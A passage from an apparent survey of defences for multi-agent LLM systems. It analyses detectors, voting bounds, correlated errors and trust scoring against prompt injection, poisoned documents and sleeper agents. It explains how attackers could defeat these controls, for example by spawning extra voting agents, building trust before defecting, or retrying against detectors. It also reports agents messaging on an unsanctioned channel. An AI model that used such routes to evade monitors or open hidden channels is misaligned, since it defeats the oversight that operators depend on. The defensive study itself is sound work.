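| Detector | F1 with rounds | F1 without rounds | False positives with rounds | False positives without rounds |
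|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the graph-based methods 0.72 with rounds and 0.38 without, but these figures appear to cover different sets of methods. The 0.72 is close to G-Safeguard's average alone, while the 0.38 is the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. AcMAS's lead over G-Safeguard grows from 0.23 with rounds to 0.50 without, not from 0.22 to 0.55 as the abstract states.

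In the tests with rounds, part of the gap between AcMAS and G-Safeguard may arise because G-Safeguard's threshold was tuned less carefully. G-Safeguard had a 91–94% chance of ranking a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one, yet it wrongly flagged 23% of honest agents. Its F1 score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

Without synchronised rounds, G-Safeguard's chance of ranking the two agents correctly fell to 61–71%, and changing the detection threshold can't fix this. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained G-Safeguard on unsynchronised runs. If they didn't, the result shows only that a detector trained on rounds fails without them, and graph-based detection might still work after retraining. They didn't test SAIGuard, whose simulation also treats each layer as a round.

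On HotPotQA with rounds, AcMAS's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.87 when Xu and colleagues stopped updating the prototype. Without rounds, the prototype never updates, yet AcMAS scored 0.93 on the same benchmark. The paper doesn't explain why a fixed prototype did better without rounds.

### Restoring an agent

AcMAS also uses the prototype to repair a flagged agent. As the agent writes its response again, AcMAS changes its activation to

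new h = h + λ(μ − h),

where λ rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at 0.35. An agent at a distance of 0.20 moves about 35% of the way towards the prototype.

In the reported tests, this recovered nearly all the accuracy that the attacks had destroyed:

| Condition | CSQA | GSM8K | HotPotQA, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
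| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

Xu and colleagues also kept AcMAS's detector but isolated the flagged agents instead of repairing them. On HotPotQA, where five agents have separate jobs, the share of tasks that reached a final answer fell from 98% to 68%, and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. Because the detector stayed the same, this is good evidence that repair preserved work that isolation lost.

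It is less clear how the repair recovers a missing fact. In the paper's illustration, an agent's memory contains the false claim that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and after the repair the agent correctly answers Bloemfontein. The prototype contains no information about Tolkien, so the answer presumably came from the model's training. A supplier's latest price couldn't come from there. If an attacker changed that price in the archivist's notes, moving the activation towards normal wouldn't restore the correct price, and the false note would still be in memory.

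Detection takes little time. On one A100 graphics processor, extracting the activation took 2.3 milliseconds and computing the distance took less than 1 millisecond. A repair took 185.3 milliseconds, reported as 12.4% of the time the model normally needs. That repair time is surprisingly short if the agent has to write its whole response again.

### When the task changes

A prototype built from one kind of task can be useless for another. Xu and colleagues built one from 100 harmless CSQA runs and tested it on InjecAgent's tool tasks, where AcMAS flagged every honest agent. The false positive rate was still 70% after they added 150 harmless runs of the new tasks, and fell to 7% after 300. They say building a new prototype from scratch would take only 50 to 100 runs, but the company would first have to notice that the tasks had changed.

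Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on harmless runs of single agents to predict wrong tool calls, then tested them under attack. With Qwen2.5-14B and one type of attack, the probe had only a 43% chance of ranking a wrong call as riskier than a right one, which is worse than guessing. Sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagreed reached 73%, and doesn't require access to the model's internals. The probes did better under the other attacks, at 70% to 73%. A wrong tool call isn't the same as a compromised agent, so this doesn't contradict AcMAS's results, but it shows that a signal learned from harmless runs may fail under attack.

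### If the model runs elsewhere

Like CP-WBFT's probe, AcMAS needs access to a model's activations, which rules out most hosted models. Xu and colleagues reply that many companies run open models locally for sensitive work and send only harder questions to a provider. AcMAS could protect the local agents in a mixed group, but it couldn't check or repair the hosted ones. SAIGuard reads text, so it can cover both kinds.

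Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial solution in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on labelled attacks to recognise when an agent's latest tool result contained an injected instruction. Across eight open models, the probes had a 93–98% chance of ranking a step with an injected instruction above a harmless one, even with new attacks and tasks. The researchers then had a small local model, Qwen3-8B, read transcripts from other models. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations did about as well as probes on the models that wrote the transcripts. A company might therefore be able to monitor a hosted agent by running its transcript through a local model, though the researchers haven't shown this for closed models.

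Dong and colleagues' probe reads the activation before the agent writes anything, whereas AcMAS waits for the last token, so the probe can trigger a warning in time to change the response. When it fired, they started the agent's reasoning with a short reminder about injected instructions. On difficult tasks, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Giving the reminder at every turn protected the models about as well, but their success rates on harmless tasks were 54.3% and 82.4%, compared with 69.1% and 89.7% when the reminder was given only after the probe fired.

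However, an agent can be exposed to an attack without obeying it, and these experiments involved only single agents. In the supplier team, the probe might react when the reader opens the PDF. But the reader rewrites the request as an ordinary task before the dispatcher sees it, and Dong and colleagues didn't test whether the signal remains after such a rewrite.

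## When the attacker is not the one the defence was tested on

Dong and colleagues did not test the reworded request. Most defences have a similar gap between the attackers in their tests and those a company might face.

| Defence | What it relies on | Attackers in its own tests | A harder attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | Most evaluators are honest and score answers alike | Workers with obvious tampering, helped by colluding evaluators | A worker with a plausible wrong answer |
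| CP-WBFT | Right answers come with higher confidence | Weaker models with ordinary instructions | An agent that lies about its confidence |
| Fixed list of tools | The permitted tools can't do the harm | Injections that ignored the list | A request that needs only permitted tools |
| G-Safeguard | Attacks resemble the labelled examples | The kinds of attack it trained on | A new kind of attack |
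| BlindGuard | Attackers differ from most of the group | Three attackers per group | Attackers who persuade most of the group before the check |
| AcMAS | Compromised agents have unusual activations | Stealthy injections, tool attacks and memory attacks | Someone who knows what the detector measures |

For votes and evaluations, the main question is whether the agents fail independently. For detectors, it is whether they can recognise the attack.

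### One poisoned document, seven voters

Suppose seven agents vote, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of them, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least four, which happens with probability

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27%. With fifteen voters, the risk falls to about 0.003%.

Now suppose that all the agents read the same PDF from a supplier. The PDF has a 5% chance of being poisoned, and if it is, it compromises every agent. The attacker then wins at least 5% of the time, however many agents vote. Adding the independent risk from before gives a total of 5.3% with seven voters and 5.0% with fifteen.

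A poisoned document may not compromise every agent that reads it. The next table still uses the 5% chance that the PDF is poisoned, but omits the other risk and assumes that the agents react to the poison independently of each other (own arithmetic).

| Chance that the poison turns a given reader | Risk with 7 voters | Risk with 15 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.63% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
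| 60% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Extra voters help only if the poison turns fewer than half of its readers. Above half, they make the attacker's success more certain.

This can happen without collusion. Yang and colleagues list a shared model, prompt, search tool or poisoned source as possible causes, and point out that message content can't establish that the agents are independent.

### How often models make the same mistake

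Agents that read different documents may still share weaknesses, because developers train their models in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. On the other, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

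When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't pick out a lone correct model.

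Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the judges always fail together). They made ten judges by prompting five open models in two ways each, and had them choose the better of two responses. With ρ at 0.206, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. However many similar judges they added, the number could never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.9 (own arithmetic). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for error rates: when every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models doesn't necessarily drive the error to zero.

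The effective number describes how much statistical information the judges provide. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. A simple model gives some idea of the effect on a vote. Suppose the seven agents still have a 10% risk each, but in a fraction r of cases they all stand or fall together. The correlation between any two agents is then r, and the majority falls with probability

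r × 10% + (1 − r) × 0.27%.

At a correlation of 0.21 this is 2.3%, more than eight times the risk with independent agents (own arithmetic).

Other patterns with the same correlation would give different risks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models might each get half the questions wrong, with every pair wrong together on a quarter of them, as if their errors were independent. A majority vote would then be wrong 25% of the time if all three fail on the same quarter, but 75% of the time if all three never fail together (own example).

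Chen also measured how often 67 models all failed together on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), compared with 2.3% in a forecast based on the pairwise correlations. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small sample, but no vote among those models could have got any of the 17 right.

### Mixing models

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors, but the measured benefit is small. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Chen found that errors among 15 models had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

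The strongest models may have the most correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Mixing strong and weak models made more difference. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open one was 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. According to the paper's introduction, mixing gives the highest majority accuracy, but this is true only for the safety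 set.

All these figures concern mistakes made without an attacker. A weak model may give a useful second opinion on a difficult question and still follow the same injected instruction as a strong one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a public competition, found that attacks which worked on robust models tended to work on less robust ones too. If this holds generally, adding weak models for variety would give little protection against an attacker who can already fool the strong ones.

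A later competition also found weaknesses shared by models from different companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a group of 63 nearly identical attack texts that succeeded against nine models from several families.

Some evidence favours mixed committees. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which injections succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models and 27–44% against frontier models. Committees of seven different models reduced this to as little as 10–19%. The survey also says that the experiment covered five models, which is hard to reconcile with committees of seven. If the figures are right, mixing helped considerably, but injections still succeeded far more often than the calculation for independent voters would suggest.

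*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a committee is safe when, for every change the attacker is allowed to make to the input, more than half of its members still give the right verdict. In its experiments, errors in mixed committees were independent enough for voting to be useful. A company can't tell whether its own committee meets this condition by testing each model on ordinary questions, because the answer depends on the attack.

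Using different models also doesn't give them different evidence. If seven models vote on the supplier team's weekly report but all rely on the reader's summary, none can notice a clause that the reader left out. The company would need a second reader to open the original PDF, and another source if the PDF itself is false.

### True statements and a false conclusion

An attacker may be able to mislead agents without planting an instruction or a lie. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network where attackers published only true posts about real news events, chosen to support a false rumour. Agents acting as neutral analysts read the posts and said what they thought had happened.

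The attack success rate, the share of analysts' answers that adopted the false conclusion, averaged 74.4% for eight proprietary models and 70.6% for six open ones. It ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. Asking two open models to reason step by step raised their rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. But greater ability doesn't always increase the risk. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the rate was 65.9% for the largest model and 85.5% for the smallest.

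Hu and colleagues then added either a majority vote among several analysts or an AI judge that could read both the analysts' reports and the original posts. Both versions still accepted the false conclusion more than half the time, and the judge did only slightly better than the vote. The main results don't include a comparison with unselected posts about the same events, so they don't show how many of the rumours the models would have accepted anyway.

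The supplier team could make a similar mistake. Suppose its archive contains three true notes: a supplier changed its bank in May, closed a warehouse in June and faced a lawsuit in July. An agent might conclude that the supplier is close to bankruptcy. In fact, the supplier moved to a larger warehouse, and the court dismissed the lawsuit.

A message filter that checks the notes one at a time would find no false statement or injected instruction, because the error lies in a connection that no note states. A vote might not reveal the error either, because seven analysts who read the same notes may all make the same connection. Their agreement would not mean that separate evidence supports the conclusion. A detector that looks for outliers could even flag the one analyst who doubts the bankruptcy.

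False evidence from a single agent can also mislead a group whose members each know part of the truth. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could usually combine their information, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence seriously reduced their success. Some honest agents kept passing on the false evidence after the deceiver left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less certain of the false answer but did not lead them to the right one.

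The paper recommends separating first-hand evidence from repetition and checking whether sources are independent. In the supplier team's case, a record of where each note came from might show that all three came from the same competitor. The check would be less useful if that competitor had used three apparently unrelated accounts. It also wouldn't supply the missing facts about the new warehouse and the dismissed case.

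Hu and colleagues suggest comparing how several models' beliefs develop and treating unusually strong agreement as a possible sign of manipulation, but they didn't test this. Voting, by contrast, treats strong agreement as a reason for confidence. Honest agents also agree strongly when the facts are clear, so a company can't tell from agreement alone whether its agents have been manipulated.

### Known, new and adaptive attacks

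A detector may face an attack like those in its training data, an unfamiliar one, or one that somebody adapted to get past it. An unfamiliar attack was enough to make G-Safeguard much less accurate.

BlindGuard and SAIGuard avoid that problem by training without attacks. But their tests used existing benchmarks such as InjecAgent and PoisonRAG, whose creators were not trying to defeat these detectors, so the attacks were new to the detectors but not adapted to them. Good results on these benchmarks are evidence that the detectors work against unfamiliar attacks of that general sort, and much weaker evidence that they work against an attacker who studies the detector.

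Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found the same mismatch across the wider field. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 14 searched for effective attacks automatically, while researchers still tested defences mainly on hand-written ones. They warn that this creates a false sense of security. Five of the 37 papers aimed to get past a defence (own count). Most of this work concerns single agents, so it doesn't show how much worse G-Safeguard or AcMAS would perform against such attacks.

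The benchmarks can also favour a defence by leaving out difficult but legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues found that many defences did well by suppressing outside content, which does little harm if the user's request already specifies every step. In the earlier example, however, the agents have to act on what they read in the supplier's letter.

Static tests usually measure the chance that one attempt succeeds, but a real attacker can try again. If a detector stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of 14 attempts succeeds 51% of the time, and at least one of 50 succeeds 92% of the time (own arithmetic). The true risk may be lower if similar attempts fail for the same reason, or if the company blocks the sender after the first alarm. A useful report of an adaptive test would therefore state how many attempts the attacker had, what they knew about the defence,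 and whether they could see which attempts raised an alarm.

Structural defences also need testing against attackers who know how they work. CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents, looked strong until Lee and colleagues added an agent that always claimed full confidence. Knowing what is on an approved-address list helps an attacker less, because they still can't send email to any other address, although the list might help them find a permitted recipient who could misuse the folder.

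Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and its coordination with other agents, and gives a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Many attacks aren't confined to one layer, though. A memory attack, for instance, may later show up in a message. Chu also found no benchmark that covered attacks that build up over several sessions or lie dormant in a trained model. None of those benchmarks would cover a supplier that added one misleading note to the archive each week.

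### When each side's reply holds

Supporters of structural defences can reply that a fixed rule doesn't have to recognise an attack. The approved-address list would still work even if an unknown method compromised all seven agents, as long as they couldn't change the list or send the folder another way.

The reply is weaker for votes and evaluations. DecentLLMs doesn't have to identify the dishonest evaluators, but it still depends on the honest ones to recognise a bad answer.

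A detector doesn't necessarily need an honest majority. AcMAS compares each agent with a standard built from earlier harmless runs, so in principle it could flag all seven agents at once. But when agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates the standard using the agents it hasn't flagged, so a compromise it repeatedly misses could gradually shift the standard until the compromise looks normal.

BlindGuard, by contrast, needs most of the agents to be sound even though it doesn't count votes, because it compares them with one another.

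Combining defences helps most when they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose a poisoned PDF defeats the vote 5% of the time and a detector catches 90% of those cases, leaving a risk of 0.5%. If the detector uses the same model as the voters and reads the same PDF, text that defeats the vote may also get past the detector, and the risk could stay close to 5% (own arithmetic). Text that gets past both still can't add an address to the address list, because the list doesn't depend on interpreting the PDF.

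## When agents join, leave and change their connections

Most defences depend on some fact about the group that can change during a run, such as how many members it has or who writes to whom. The list of approved email addresses is an exception, and would work as well for seventy agents as for seven.

| Change | Example in the supplier team | What it can upset |
|---|---|---|
| A new member joins | A supplier's own agent comes in to answer questions about prices | The share of bad agents in a vote |
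| An agent creates another | The reader starts three helpers to work through a backlog of PDFs | The share of bad agents, and a detector's picture of normal behaviour |
| A link changes | The dispatcher starts receiving messages directly from the reader | The condition on the communication graph |
| An agent passes on a permission | The writer lets a helper use the archive | Limits on tools, and ControlValve's permitted sequence of calls |

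### How two bad agents become four

With seven voting agents, the one-third bound allows two bad ones. If one of those two creates two more agents that also vote as the attacker wishes, four of the nine agents are bad, but the bound still allows only two. The attacker has exceeded the bound without compromising any of the five honest agents.

Losing an honest agent can also break the bound, as the table shows (own arithmetic).

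| Event | Bad agents | All agents | Within the one-third bound? | Honest majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| One honest agent leaves | 2 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Or a bad agent creates two voters | 4 | 9 | No | Yes |
| It then creates two more | 6 | 11 | No | No |

Requiring several signatures doesn't help if bad agents can create new agents that can also sign. If an answer needs five signatures, two bad agents must get three honest members to sign with them. If they first create two more bad agents, they need only one honest member.

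Honest agents could create extra voters too, but then the result would depend on which side created them faster. The company can avoid this by giving each admitted member one vote, however many helpers it creates. The two bad agents would still have two votes out of seven.

### Admission comes before the vote

The company needs a way to tell members from helpers before it can apply that rule. The agents can't vote on which of them are members, because the result would depend on who already had a vote.

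Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined networks in which one participant can pose as many. It showed that if such a network admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for, q bad members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. In the supplier team, a rule requiring two agents to vouch for each newcomer would let the two bad agents admit as many others as they liked. If the rule required three, they would need to persuade an honest agent to vouch for only one newcomer, which could then join them in vouching for the rest.

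A network can also test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses most of a computer's capacity. Douceur proved that such tests must reach every newcomer at the same time, because otherwise one participant can pass them repeatedly under different names. Such tests work poorly for agents, which may join one at a time during a run.

Douceur concluded that only a central authority can reliably prevent the attack in practice. Inside one company this is manageable, because the software that starts the agents can also issue their identities. It becomes harder as more organisations take part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. It cites Moltbook,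 a social network for agents, with over 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 established human owners. That is roughly 88 agents per owner (own arithmetic), so a vote among the agents would be a poor measure of how many people supported a proposal.

Giving newcomers less influence offers only limited protection. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base that limits the influence of each new identity, but acknowledges that an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. If each had one-hundredth of a normal vote, a thousand would together have as much influence as ten ordinary members (own example). The paper proposes limiting how quickly identities can appear, charging the operators who register them, and looking for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

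Certifying operators is laborious. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority must in practice check manually or in person that each participant has exactly one identity, and it must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

A certificate may also be a poor guide to how an agent will behave later. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume stable identities and don't deal with replaced code. An operator could build an agent's reputation with one model, then switch to another under the same name, so the company would need to recheck an agent whenever its model or code changed.

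### More agents, same evidence

Extra agents can mislead a group even if they are all honest. If the reader agent and its three helpers all summarise the same PDF, the team has four reports from one source.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured the effect with more than 20,000 language-model calls on synthetic documents. Bara kept the source fixed and increased the number of reports about it from 1 to 32. A method that treated the reports as independent became far too confident. The range it gave contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. Raising the number of separate sources to 16, while holding the number of reports constant, removed the problem.

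Comparing the reports' text didn't show how many sources they had. Bara tested a method that groups similar reports to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by 0.04. The software that creates the helpers would therefore need to record which documents each one read and count the evidence by document.

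### When links change

Self-Anchored Consensus, the protocol from Lee and colleagues, lets each agent discard a few of its neighbours, so it needs a graph with spare links. In the six-agent graph shown earlier that met this condition, X had two neighbours, A and B. If X loses its link to A, it may discard B and stop receiving messages altogether. Losing one of the graph's nine links is enough to break the condition (own check).

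A detector could cause this loss. If G-Safeguard wrongly flagged A and cut its outgoing links, X would receive messages only from B. A company that combined the two defences would have to recheck the graph after every cut.

Adding an agent is less of a problem for the graph itself, because a newcomer linked to two existing members leaves the condition intact (own check). But the protocol also assumes that no reliable agent in this graph has more than one bad neighbour. If A already has one, linking a bad newcomer to A breaks that assumption.

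Agents may also find channels that the designer didn't plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' actual communication graph therefore differed from the designed one, although this wasn't an injection attack.

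The supplier team's archive is an approved channel that could mislead a designer in the same way. The dispatcher can find the reader's summary there even if the reader has no link to the dispatcher. A graph of direct messages would omit that route.

### What a created agent inherits

ControlValve draws its graph of permitted calls before the run. A helper that the reader creates later isn't on the graph, so the code blocks every call to it. This is safe, but it makes the new helpers useless. The designer could reserve places on the graph for future helpers, but would then have to decide in advance what those helpers may know and do.

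*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) sets out rules for helper agents that a parent agent creates. A helper receives all, some or none of its parent's memory, and its role determines which tools it can use. By default, only its parent or the main agent may shut it down.

They found violations of these rules in a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for agents, and reproduced them with models from five other vendors. They therefore attribute the weaknesses to the framework, not to a particular model. In one case, an agent could shut down another agent created by the same parent. Shutting down an honest voter this way could break the one-third bound, as in the table above.

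Following the rules wouldn't stop a new agent from inheriting a planted instruction along with its parent's full memory. If the PDF-reading agent creates a helper after opening the poisoned PDF, the helper may start with the attacker's request in its memory. Cai and colleagues propose giving each new agent only the memories its role requires. This would help if the software could recognise that the request had nothing to do with reading PDFs.

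The rule on tools also leaves a gap, because it limits the new agent's tools according to that agent's role, not its parent's permissions. By itself, the rule would allow a reader agent without an email tool to create a dispatcher agent that had one. Muruaga's rule that permissions can never grow when one agent delegates to another would prevent this.

Taking back what an agent has inherited is harder. If the company deletes the request from the reader's memory, a helper may still have a copy. Cai and colleagues suggest tracking revisions to keep the copies consistent. Yang and colleagues warn that revoking a permission may not recover credentials or other authority that agents have already passed on.

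### A new size is different from a changing group

Graph-based detectors can plausibly adapt to changes in a group. G-Safeguard worked on groups much larger than those in its training data, so a company that adds agents between runs might not need to retrain it.

An agent that joins during a run poses a different problem because it has no history. G-Safeguard describes each agent by everything it has written so far, and a newcomer has written nothing. INFA-Guard looks for agents that change their position, so it may miss a helper that inherited the attacker's request and never held another position. Newcomers also make it harder to keep the group synchronised, and G-Safeguard already did much worse without synchronised rounds.

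Cutting off an agent doesn't necessarily cut off the agents it created. If the reader creates a helper before G-Safeguard flags the reader, the helper keeps its own links and can still spread the request. G-Safeguard would have to flag the helper separately, or the company would need a rule that suspends an agent's helpers along with it.

BlindGuard compares each agent with the rest of the group, so newly created agents can change what it treats as normal. Suppose the bad agents all agree with one another, and so do the honest agents. If four of nine agents are bad, BlindGuard still rates the bad ones as more unusual, even though they exceed the one-third bound. If six of eleven are bad, it rates the honest ones as more unusual and cuts them off (own calculation).

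AcMAS avoids this problem because it compares agents with earlier harmless runs. But it flagged every honest agent when the tasks changed, so it might also flag an honest newcomer with an unfamiliar job.

### Updating trust during a run

A company could let an agent's influence depend on its record. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger activates them.

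A small language model checks each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction isn't clearly harmless, DynaTrust asks a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror's vote has a weight equal to its trust score multiplied by the confidence it states. The result then changes the sender's trust score,

trust = a / (a + b),

where a grows after each safe instruction and b grows, by a much larger amount, after each unsafe one. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all the agent's links and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but a clean memory and trust score.

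Li and colleagues tested this on programming tasks in four agent frameworks, with agents running on DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence. These figures exclude attacks that the underlying model refused by itself. With DynaTrust, the groups completed 84.9% of harmless tasks, almost as many as without a defence (85.4%).

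They also tested the system with some parts removed. The table averages their 20 combinations of framework and model (own arithmetic).

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 7% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 41% | 14.9% |
| Everything except the updating of trust | 80% | 6.6% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92% | 2.4% |

Updating trust raised the share of attacks blocked by about 12 points, so most of the protection came from the other parts. The jump from 41% to 80% is puzzling because the first check only decides which instructions the jury sees. Perhaps the jury-only version also lacked some of the steps for isolating agents.

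### A patient attacker

An attacker could exploit a record-based system by first behaving well for a long time. Li and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty for an unsafe instruction, so this example assumes that an unsafe instruction counts five times as much as a safe one. The agent starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which gives it full trust, as in DynaTrust.

| Safe instructions beforehand | Trust after one unsafe instruction | Unsafe instructions needed to fall below 0.3 |
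|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 48 |

A larger penalty would lower these numbers, but an agent with a long record would still get more tolerance. Giving less weight to older evidence would reduce this advantage, but it would also make an agent's bad record count for less over time.

Li and colleagues followed one sleeper agent through a run of 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Trust in the agent fell sharply after an attack at turn 7, but DynaTrust didn't replace it until turn 69. The jury could still block individual instructions before then, so the earlier attacks didn't necessarily all succeed. In the supplier team, though, the dispatcher would cause harm by sending the contract folder even once.

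A good record also helps an agent qualify for the jury. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could protect its own members if it dominated the experts on one subject. Such a group might be small, since DynaTrust chooses jurors by expertise rather than asking every agent.

DynaTrust gives agents full trust at the start, so it also needs rules for admitting new ones. In the example above, a new agent loses its place after a single detected attack, but this does little to deter an attacker who can keep creating new agents.

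Yang and colleagues list two similar systems, A-Trust and Ev-Trust, and point out that reducing an agent's future influence doesn't remove false evidence it has already put into memory or a group decision.

### How little testing there has been

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation works in September 2026 and found only two that let membership change during a run. Agent-BOM and *When Child Inherits* let agents create other agents to a limited extent, under a single administrator. Yang and colleagues classify both as evaluations of attacks or failures, so none of the 44 evaluates a defence while membership changes. DynaTrust replaces agents during a run, but it is not among the 44 because its main contribution is a defence.

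Simulations of open networks can make attackers too easy to identify. *Internet 3.0* (2025) tested ways of ranking agents when 5 to 10 of them colluded by calling one another to look popular. A ranking based only on usage gave the colluders the most weight, while one that also considered competence, speed, cost and risk gave them much less. But the simulation made the colluders slightly slower and riskier than average, so the second ranking would have given them less weight even without detecting the collusion. An attacker could avoid that penalty by running agents that did good work.

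Yang and colleagues recommend testing agents from separate organisations at every stage, from discovery and admission to removal. A company could start more simply by letting one agent in its own test system create helpers halfway through a run and comparing the results with those of a fixed team.

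## False alarms, delay, cost and repair

Most tasks in ordinary use presumably involve no attack, so the drawbacks of a defence mainly affect harmless work. A structural defence may need extra model calls or block some legitimate tasks. A detector often needs little computing, but its mistakes add up when it checks many agents over many rounds.

### Counting the model calls

An agent that answers a question alone makes one call to a language model. Seven voters that answer once and reconsider twice make 7 × 3 = 21 calls. A design like DecentLLMs, with ten workers and nine evaluators, takes 10 + 9 = 19 calls if each evaluator scores all the answers together, and 10 + (9 × 10) = 100 if each scores them one at a time.

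The calls also differ in length. The table assumes a question takes 500 tokens, an answer takes 300, and each voter rereads all seven answers in the second and third rounds (own arithmetic).

| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens the models read |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 500 |
| Seven voters, three rounds | 21 | 39,900 |
| Ten workers, nine evaluators, answers scored together | 19 | 36,500 |
| Ten workers, nine evaluators, answers scored one at a time | 100 | 77,000 |

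Scoring each answer separately roughly doubles the amount an evaluator has to read. But if an answer contains an instruction to mark the others down, an evaluator that reads one answer at a time can't apply it to them.

Calls in the same round can run in parallel, so 21 calls needn't take 21 times as long as one. But each round lasts as long as its slowest call. If 5% of calls are unusually slow, a single agent making one call has a 5% chance of delay, while seven voters making 21 calls between them have a 66% chance (own arithmetic). DecentLLMs also spends time combining scores, which accounts for at least part of its 221-second latency.

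The detectors with published timings are much faster. AcMAS took about 3 milliseconds to check an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, and Paul and Nandy's four controls added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run. The approved-address list needs no model call.

A fast defence can still have other drawbacks. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that stronger protection consistently took more time and tokens. No type of defence did well on all four of scalability, resistance to attack, overhead and coverage. AcMAS is fast, but it fits this pattern because it covers only models whose activations the company can read.

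### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector checks eight agents after each of five rounds and wrongly flags an honest agent 3% of the time. It makes 40 checks per task, so the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ = 70%,

if the errors are independent. The 3% is only an illustration. The next table adds three rates from the experiments described earlier and the rate a company would need to keep false alarms to one task in twenty (own arithmetic).

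| False positive rate per check | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Average false alarms per task |
|---|---|---|
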